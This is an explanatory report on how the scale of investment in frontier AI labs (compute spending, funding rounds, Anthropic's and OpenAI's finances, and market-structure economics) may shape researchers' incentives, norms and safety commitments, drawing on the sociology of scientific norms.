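# How the scale of investment in frontier AI labs shapes researchers' incentives, norms and safety commitments

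## What a frontier AI lab is and how norms form among researchers

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of a larger company, that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The work is expensive. Anthropic, one of these labs, spent nearly $10 billion on infrastructure and compute (the computing capacity a lab uses to develop or run its models) in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Much of the industry's money has come from outside investors, who want a return. Yet many of the labs began more like university departments, as idealistic research groups that prized openness and collaboration, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). This raises the question of whether the money has changed what researchers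 publish, what they expect of one another and how well their employers keep public promises about safety.

### Which organisations count

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls "frontier" a moving label, since the best model of one year is ordinary the next. Legislators need a fixed threshold, so they use the number of arithmetic operations it took to train a model. EU law singles out models that took 10^25 operations, and California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. California's count includes the original training and any later modification (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). Under the California law, anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Those with revenue above $500 million a year have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities they test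 for and what they will do if they find them. The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, and told a state department to review them by January 2027 and every year after that.

Legal compute thresholds may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so it is close to the quantity California counts. The disclosure probably changes little for Anthropic, because one larger model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But a rival could reach the frontier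 without crossing the legal threshold, so capability is the better marker, even though it is less precise.

At the end of 2026, five American organisations stand out for their combined capability and compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists them as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX has acquired). The leading Chinese labs belong on the list in principle, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that they are missing mostly because Epoch's research has not yet covered them. How close they are to the frontier depends on the measure. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October 2026 it was six or seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of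 hacking ability. The financial gap is much wider, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, meaning that neither has a parent company, while Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI are units of larger firms. An independent lab can be of any size or quality, and it can be publicly traded. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch's general capabilities index in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic had its initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares to the public) the same month, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

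Independence does affect where a lab gets its computers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, while labs inside larger firms presumably use mostly their parent companies' machines. An independent lab therefore has to find the money to rent computers, and Anthropic rents some of its computers from Google, which owns a competing lab.

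### What the money buys, and how researchers share in it

Training sets a model's internal parameters. Kaplan describes two stages. In pretraining, the model gets better at compressing, or equivalently predicting, very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, which is how it learns to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out jobs for them.

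Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before an IPO. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Most of the bill was therefore an investment in models that customers were not yet paying to use.

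Researchers hold a stake in that bet through equity, an ownership share in the company that often makes up a large part of their pay. The shares usually vest, meaning that researchers come to own them over time. Someone whose shares vest evenly over four years keeps half of them if they quit after two. Equity therefore ties researchers' wealth to the company's value, and vesting gives them a financial reason to stay.

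### Incentives and norms

An incentive is what a person stands to gain or lose by doing something. A norm is a behavior that colleagues expect of each other and maintain through approval, disapproval and example. For example, a researcher might discover a week before a launch that one of the lab's safety tests was faulty. She has an incentive to keep quiet if a delay would lower the value of her shares, but there is a norm against it if her colleagues would think less of her for doing so. Money changes incentives immediately. Whether it also changes norms is harder to establish but matters more in the long run, because norms still influence people when nobody is checking.

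A norm is also different from what people actually do. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, quoted in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, called norms standards "by which actual behavior is judged". A group can break a norm often and still hold it. Robert Merton, the sociologist whose essay *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) is the starting point for most later work on the subject, used the First World War as his example. Scientists on each side accused the enemy's scientists of nationalistic bias, and the accusation only made sense because everyone still thought bias was a fault.

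One practical way to tell the two apart is to look at what people hide. *Debunking the Myth of Value-Neutral Virginity* treats scientists as weighing their own interests against the likely reaction of colleagues, and compares some infractions to jaywalking, which everyone sees and nobody minds. A scientist may say openly that she is holding back an exciting result until publication, but she will be much less open about the failed studies she left unpublished. By that test, a lab where people withhold results without embarrassment has a different norm from one where they withhold them and make excuses.

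Merton thought scientists passed on their norms "by precept and example", enforced them with sanctions, and in time made them part of their own conscience. If that is right, money can affect a norm in roughly three ways.

Secrecy can change who joins a lab and who stays. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites earlier research finding that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. If those who dislike secrecy turn down jobs at a lab or leave after a year, the lab's shared expectations shift even if nobody changes their mind.

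Investment can change what newcomers learn by watching who gets ahead. Houssard compared how academic and industrial researchers handle papers and the accompanying code, using about 9,000 papers from four areas of AI. The two groups worked quite differently, and teams that mixed them leaned towards industry's practices. The mixed teams also did better with both their papers and their code, so a doctoral student could easily conclude that working as industry does leads to success. But the mixed teams may have succeeded because they had more computing power, and the study measured practices, which are at best indirect evidence of norms.

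The scale of investment can also change what gets punished, or what stops being punished. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi, who reported the firings, also describes leading researchers at these companies criticising rivals and airing their views on the AI race with few restrictions. Such firings might teach colleagues to guard dangerous secrets or to keep quiet generally, and the firings alone don't show which.

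Norms of caution can spread by all three routes as easily as norms of haste. A lab that pays well and is known for caution may attract careful people, who then promote others like themselves.

### Merton's norms and Mitroff's opposites

Any claim that money has changed researchers' norms requires some idea of what those norms were before. Merton described four norms of science.

Merton called the first norm "communism", though later writers mostly say communalism. It holds that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit, so secrecy violates it. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish. People admired his talent but disapproved of his failure to publish important discoveries. Universalism means judging a claim without regard to its author's nationality, religion or class. Merton was writing against Nazi "Aryan science", and remarked that no Nuremberg decree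 could invalidate the Haber process, a way of making ammonia. Organised scepticism means that scientists should suspend judgement until the evidence is in, including on subjects that churches, governments or businesses would rather leave unexamined.

Merton attributed disinterestedness in science to expert rivals checking each other's results. This checking controls a wide range of motives, selfish ones included, because a false claim rarely benefits the person who makes it. He did not think scientists were selfless, and he found no satisfactory evidence that they had more integrity than other people. Because the norm depends on checking, he expected trouble wherever experts answer mainly to laypeople, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. He also held that communalism was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and noted that scientists such as Einstein had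 taken out patents, in some cases to make sure the public could use the work. A company that sells to the public and keeps many of its experiments private fits poorly with both norms.

Scientists fell short of Merton's norms long before frontier AI labs existed. Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh, spent three and a half years following 42 of the most prestigious scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and published the results in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). He interviewed them in four rounds, between missions. Mitroff wrote in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer. One scientist told him, "The disinterested scientist is a myth," and said his own public statements were stronger than his beliefs because nobody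 listens to neutral ones.

The scientists defended all this. They argued that nobody would fight the physical and bureaucratic difficulties of getting data from the moon without a strong commitment to some idea, and that partisans on both sides make sure someone presents all the evidence. One of them firmly distinguished lacking objectivity from cheating. Mitroff concluded that science has counter-norms, and his list, which *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduces, pairs each of Merton's norms with an opposite. The counter-norm to sharing results is a right to control one's discoveries, under which secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act". The counter-norm to impersonal judgement is weighing a claim by who makes it. Under others, scientists serve their close colleagues as well as science at large, and believe their own findings utterly while doubting everyone else's. Mitroff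 thought science needed both sets. In a passage that Davis (2007) quotes, he argued that each norm restrains another, and that science would probably collapse if any of them were unrestrained.

Some of this may be specific to lunar science. Mitroff sought out people attached to pet theories, and one interviewee warned him that lunar physics was unusual because theorists dominated it. Mitroff also granted that many of the reasons people gave were probably rationalisations. Still, more recent evidence also suggests lukewarm support for Merton's norms. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* reports that only small majorities of surveyed researchers backed sharing, scepticism and impersonal judgement, and that a small majority thought researchers should change their interests to get funding.

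Mitroff's scientists were secretive and partisan even though none of them was likely to get rich by being right about the origin of the moon. So secrecy or overstatement at an AI lab is not by itself evidence that capital caused it. The evidence would have to be that the behavior changed over time, or that it differs between labs that depend on money in different ways.

### From costs to conduct

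The case that money on this scale changes researchers' conduct has four steps:

1. Frontier models cost more than a lab can pay for out of its own income, so it takes outside capital.
2. Capital brings obligations, to investors who expect growth and to suppliers who hold signed contracts.
3. Obligations put managers under pressure to release products and protect revenue.
4. Managers pass the pressure on, and researchers change what they study, publish or object to.

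Any of these could fail. A lab with a rich parent may need no outside capital, and an independent one may eventually earn enough to do without it. Investors can be patient, or hold too few votes to insist on anything. Contracts are harder to put off than investors, and Downing reports that Anthropic has $800 billion of them for AI chips. The pressure on managers can also push them towards caution. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation, or they will lose their best researchers.

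The last step has the most evidence against it so far. Top researchers are so scarce that some command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them leverage over the managers who are supposed to be pressing them. At OpenAI, researchers have put pressure on managers. The company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of its researchers had criticised in public. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting state bills on transparency and auditing. They have an obvious reason to credit themselves, and a company spokesperson attributed the policy changes to the technology's rapid advance. But a source close to the Trump administration, who had no wish to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI.

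Comparing independent labs with units of larger firms gives a rough test of the argument. If researchers' conduct changed because their labs needed outside capital, it should have changed more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google DeepMind. If it changed because of competition or security worries, it should look much the same at all the labs. The comparison is imperfect because the labs hire from the same small pool of people, who carry habits from one employer to the next.

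## Why developing a frontier model takes so much capital

A frontier lab's three main costs are R&D compute (all the computing used to develop models), inference, and staff. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three labs, and R&D compute, most of which goes to work that customers never see, was the largest cost at each.

### Where the money goes

The final training run, the single large computation that produces the core of a released model, is a small part of the cost of development, although it is usually what people mean when they talk about what a model cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, basic research,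 synthetic data (model-generated material used to train other models) and models that OpenAI never released.

OpenAI doesn't publish this breakdown, so Epoch had to reconstruct it, and one company in one year might be unusual. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies publish most of their models, which makes it possible to estimate how many arithmetic operations each final run took. Denain and Wu then converted operations into dollars:

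cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The analysis assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed during most training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because a lab pays for a model's development months before release, the analysis compares each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

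Final training runs accounted for an estimated 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding that model's family lowers the figure to about 12%. The estimates are highly uncertain, but even the highest implies that more than three-quarters of the money went to something other than final runs.

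Epoch AI took total spending for the same two companies from their IPO documents and estimated Anthropic's from press reports. *The Information* had reported that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies spending of $9.7 billion. It also reported a gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch used this as its figure for inference. The same article gave $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch took to be R&D compute. The remainder is staff and everything else.

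| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and other costs | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
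| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

Epoch calls the Anthropic column somewhat speculative, because second-hand reports rarely specify which accounting definitions a company used. But the main result is fairly safe, because even if the whole remainder went to pay, Anthropic would have spent less on people than on R&D compute.

Compute spending has grown very quickly since. In November 2026 Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that OpenAI's was tripling annually and Anthropic's quadrupling. A rough check supports the Anthropic estimate, since the company's annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 90 times its 2023 spending, which implies slightly more than fourfold growth a year. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports of $16 billion in cloud spending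 in 2025 and testimony by Greg Brockman that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. It also cites reports that Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and would spend about $6 billion in the second. The total of about $9 billion is close to the $8.9 billion in Anthropic's S-1, which is some reason to trust estimates built on press reports.

### Why research uses so many chips

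Researchers can't tell in advance which changes will improve a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the work as trial and error, in which researchers devise changes and program experiments that need R&D compute to run. At the frontier there are many plausible directions, and a lab has to spend heavily to find out which ones work at scale.

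Tadepalli uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a lab's researchers become ten times as productive but have the same number of chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about three and a half. For a tenfold speedup, the lab also needs ten times the compute. The exponents are rough guesses, but any equation of this form implies that more productive researchers make chips more valuable. A lab that automates part of its research therefore has a reason to spend more on compute.

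Chips are also expensive to house and run. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI had the use of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Cloud companies pay most of the construction costs and recover them through rent, so an independent lab doesn't need the whole sum at once. But Epoch reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% over the first months of 2026, as labs competed for a tight supply. Memory, which makes up nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, is part of the problem. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for conventional memory rose by around 90% in a single quarter.

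### Why a bigger market doesn't make room for many more labs

The cost of building a frontier model keeps rising. If that cost were fixed, a growing market would make it easier to recover, and more companies would enter. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries, explains why market growth often doesn't bring in more companies. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. In some industries, such as salt, technology more or less fixes that cost, because one company's salt is as good as another's and a new firm only needs a plant. In others, firms choose how much to spend on making their product more attractive. Sutton called these costs endogenous, meaning that competition determines them.

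A simple textbook model shows the difference. If N identical firms compete in a market with total sales of S, each earns S/N² before subtracting its sunk costs. Suppose sales are $100 billion and entry costs each firm $1 billion. Up to ten firms can cover that cost, since 100/10² is 1. If sales quadruple and the entry cost stays the same, up to twenty can.

Now suppose that buyers favour the best product. In a market four times as large, winning customers with a better product is worth four times as much, but developing it costs no more than before. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend more, and its rivals have to match it or lose their customers. If spending climbs to $4 billion per firm, the extra sales only cover the higher spending, and the market again has room for just ten firms, since 400/10² is 4.

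The effect holds only if firms can raise quality mainly by spending on development and buyers broadly agree on what counts as better. In a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton showed that it weakens where buyers want different kinds of product, because a firm that wins one group gains little among the others.

Frontier AI meets the first condition reasonably well, because a lab can develop a model once and sell it to any number of customers, as long as it has the chips to serve them. The second condition is more doubtful. A company that wants an agent to rewrite its software may pay for the best model available, while one that wants to sort emails may not care. So far the market looks roughly as Sutton would predict. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were expanding faster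 than the industry overall. But this evidence covers only a few years and a few companies, and a shortage of chips could also keep newcomers out.

Sutton's theory concerns the cost of entering the market. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines how long the investment keeps its value. It treats a model's capability as a stock of capital that compute and data increase and depreciation reduces. Unlike factory machines, which lose value as they wear out, a model can work as well as it did on release and still lose most of its value, because customers pay for how it compares with the alternatives. Each lab's progress therefore reduces the value of what its rivals already own. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, and in their economic model even the market leader has to keep investing to hold its position.

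They also argue that cheaper inference raises total demand for compute, because customers redesign their software to use far more of it, for instance by letting an agent reason for longer. The paper is theoretical, and its simulations use only the mechanisms in its equations, so its results depend on the assumption that buyers care about relative capability. If buyers only need a model that is good enough, a rival's improvement should do less damage.

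### How every model can make money while the lab loses it

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to develop a model, which earns $2 billion in gross profit the next year. During that year the lab spends $5 billion on a successor. Every model so far has paid for itself, yet the lab is $3 billion short that year. If the same ratios hold, the third year is worse:

| Year | Gross profit from the previous model | Cost of the next model | Cash that year | Total so far |
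|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $1 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion | −$4 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$15 billion | −$19 billion |

The lab runs short of money in any year when its costs grow by a larger multiple than its models return. In this example, each model returns twice its cost, but the next one costs five times as much. A lab whose costs quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, would need each model to return four times its cost to break even.

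When growth stops, a lab's finances depend on whether spending or sales stopped growing. Suppose the whole industry stops scaling up after the second model, and the lab spends only $5 billion on its third. The second model still earns $10 billion, so the lab has $5 billion left over in year three and has recovered all its earlier losses. If instead sales stop growing and the second model earns only $2 billion, like the first, the lab loses $3 billion on that model and is $2 billion down overall, even if it never develops another. If it has already spent the $25 billion on a third model, it is $27 billion down. This could easily happen, because a lab has to pay for its next model before it knows how well the current one will sell.

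A rival can do similar damage in a growing market. Suppose a competitor releases a better model just before the lab releases its second, and the lab's model earns $4 billion instead of $10 billion. The lab loses $1 billion on that model and still needs $25 billion for the third to keep competing. It must therefore raise $21 billion from outside in year three instead of $15 billion, just after losing its lead. If it drops out, its existing model will lose value as others improve.

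Real accounts are harder to interpret than this. Epoch estimates that Anthropic earned $1.8 billion in 2025 after paying for inference, and spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Whether each Claude model has paid for itself depends on how much of the experimental work one counts as part of its cost. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final training runs, so a model could earn far more than its final run cost and still not cover its share of the research.

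Growth on this scale also has a physical limit. Epoch's article on frontier labs' compute describes a scenario in which two labs together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the total. After that they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. The growth in costs will therefore probably slow within several years, and the main question for investors is whether revenue will still be rising then.

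### Why investors pay

The best argument for spending this much is that sales have grown very fast. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that, since each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic's growth had by then slowed to sevenfold a year. But in the first quarter of 2026 its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and reports in May put it near $45 billion. Annualised figures extrapolate from a short period, so they overstate a year's sales if sales later fall.

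If sales held at that level, they would roughly match Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, which ran at close to $40 billion a year. A lab in that position could pay for most of its current computing out of revenue. This weakens the first step of the case that money changes researchers' conduct, which is that labs can't cover their costs from their own income. That step still partly holds because labs are building ahead of their sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the largest labs' current profits.

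Investors may also hope for market power. If only a few labs can afford to compete, they might be able to charge well above cost. Zhang and Zhang describe another route, in which a better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further, until one firm takes the whole market. But having few competitors doesn't guarantee high profits. In Sutton's theory, firms spend the gains from a larger market on trying to outdo each other, which benefits customers more than shareholders.

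The largest possible prize is automation. A lab whose models could do a large share of office work would be competing for the money the world spends on wages, which is far more than it spends on software. Its models might also take over AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a report on this at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reasons that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, roughly ten times as much by her estimate, because their labour is only one ingredient of progress.

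METR withheld most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that a lab with more productive researchers would also buy more R&D compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Both views give a lab reason to want more capital, so the disagreement matters less to an investor. If Cotra is right, a lab with a lead could use its own models to extend it, whereas Tadepalli's view implies that the lead depends more on buying chips.

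### Cheap copies and a costly frontier

All this spending would be a poor investment if anyone could soon build the same model for very little, and to some extent they can. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, June 2026). The average gap on Epoch's general capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Matsuoka writes that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matches or beats leading closed models on some long coding and agent tasks at about a sixth of the price.

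Matsuoka estimates that matching the previous frontier by building on an open model costs tens of millions of dollars today and will cost about $5 million by 2030, while the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. To get that range, he assumes that the compute in a frontier run grows 2.5-fold a year, or 39-fold over four years, while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory stays scarce. These are scenarios, and they depend heavily on the $1.5 billion starting figure, which may be too high.

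Kaplan's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train is the reason to doubt Matsuoka's $1.5 billion estimate. Under Denain and Wu's formula, with their assumptions for the chip, its utilisation and its price, 10^26 operations would cost about $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic uses a different mix of chips, and reinforcement learning uses them less efficiently, so the true cost could be several times higher. Vladimir Nesov also pointed out, in a reply to backslashN, that the largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, since Kaplan said only "most". Still, the final run for a typical Claude model seems to have cost much less than $1.5 billion.

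Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, and some of his evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The test conditions varied, so the exact differences may not mean much. Outside research also finds rapid gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, estimated that algorithms were becoming more efficient somewhat faster than earlier work suggested.

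Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, particularly just after selling shares to the public. But McCandlish also backed lowering the legal compute threshold to 10^25 operations, and said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He would have had little reason to do so if the company only wanted to impress investors.

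Anthropic's costs have risen fourfold a year, even though algorithms matter so much and final runs cost so little. This is most likely because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which make up most of the cost of R&D compute. McCandlish himself said that compute is still an important foundation of AI research. Better algorithms make a given model cheaper, but labs have so far used the savings to pursue more capable ones.

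This is also why copying a frontier model can cost much less than developing one. The leading lab pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, and a follower can skip many of them. Denain and Wu note that a follower can read publications and listen to rumours, study how the leader's model behaves, or train on its answers, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

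If followers save on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and MiniMax's looks similar to both when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show whether followers save on experiments.

Whether leading is worth the money depends on what customers will pay for a head start. The $1 billion model in the earlier example earned $2 billion over a year. If a copy had ended its profits after four months, it would have earned only about $670 million, less than it cost. So far the leaders have done much better. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while open-weight models were only about four months behind. Some customers evidently pay for a model that is a few months ahead, though contracts, legal compliance and the difficulty of switching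 may keep others from leaving.

Matsuoka doubts that this will last. He calculates that if cheap models lower the price of the best ones and memory stays scarce, computers bought in 2028 and 2029 would break even only if 21% to 38% of their output sold at premium prices. He considers a share of 10% to 20% plausible. Companies are already making investment decisions for those years.

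## How labs raise the money and what they promise in return

A lab that spends more than it earns can sell shares, borrow, or sign contracts that let it pay for computers over many years. OpenAI and Anthropic have done all three. Each gives outsiders a claim on the lab's future income, and some claims create much more pressure to sell products quickly than others do.

### OpenAI's funding and Amazon's conditions

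OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. In February 2026 it announced a single round of $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). By the end of March the round had reached $122 billion, more than 18 times the 2024 sum. The investors valued the company at $730 billion before the round, or $852 billion including the new money.

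Much of this money had yet to arrive. Peers stressed in *OpenAI’s Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* that the $122 billion consisted of commitments, and Amazon's came with conditions. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, says Amazon would pay $15 billion on March 31 and would have to pay the other $35 billion once OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. The deal would lapse at the end of 2028. The notice doesn't define the milestones, but Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that one might be artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI about as capable as a person.

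Terms like these could plausibly change how a lab behaves. A company preparing to list wants to show growing sales, and a payment for reaching a capability milestone rewards getting there sooner. But the prospect of Amazon's money evidently didn't force OpenAI to list. In June, with at least $21 billion of that money still to come, OpenAI was considering postponing its IPO to 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

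Amazon also had the right to buy the shares early, and by about the end of July it had paid the full $50 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). It may have paid because OpenAI had met a milestone, or because it wanted the shares at the price agreed in February. That price looked good by November, when new investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March.

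### Anthropic's route to the stock market

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. In its IPO that November, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion. The sale beat the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders selling their own shares. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, separately bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly as much as OpenAI's March round, and received it all at once.

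Anthropic's S-1 contains the company's first detailed public accounts. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers an amended version that added the third quarter. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives cash flow for the first nine months.

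| | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $693 million | $567 million |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9 billion | about +$2.7 billion |

A company can report an operating loss while its bank balance rises, because some costs aren't paid in cash. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, for example. In the third quarter it also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

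Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of that, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $60 billion borrows $3 billion and lets the lender exchange the debt for 5% of the company. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, that 5% is worth $45 billion. The company records a loss of $42 billion, the difference between the value of the shares and the amount it borrowed, although it has paid nothing and its business has done extremely well.

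Investors in a fast-growing lab see the opposite effect in their accounts. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because its Anthropic stake rose in value, according to *Amazon FY2026 Q2 earnings analysis* (2026). The two sums cover different holdings, but both rose with Anthropic's valuation. The operating loss and cash flow are much better guides to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

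### What shareholders, lenders and suppliers want

Anthropic's shareholders gain when the company becomes more valuable. At its IPO, it was valued at $1.3 trillion, about 19 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Few investors would pay that much for a company they didn't expect to grow. If growth stopped and investors would pay only eight times revenue, the company would be worth about $540 billion.

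The growth investors are paying for depends on research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using its models to build better ones, and says the company warns that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Growth can also conflict with safety rules. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so strict enforcement would reduce revenue by enough for shareholders to notice.

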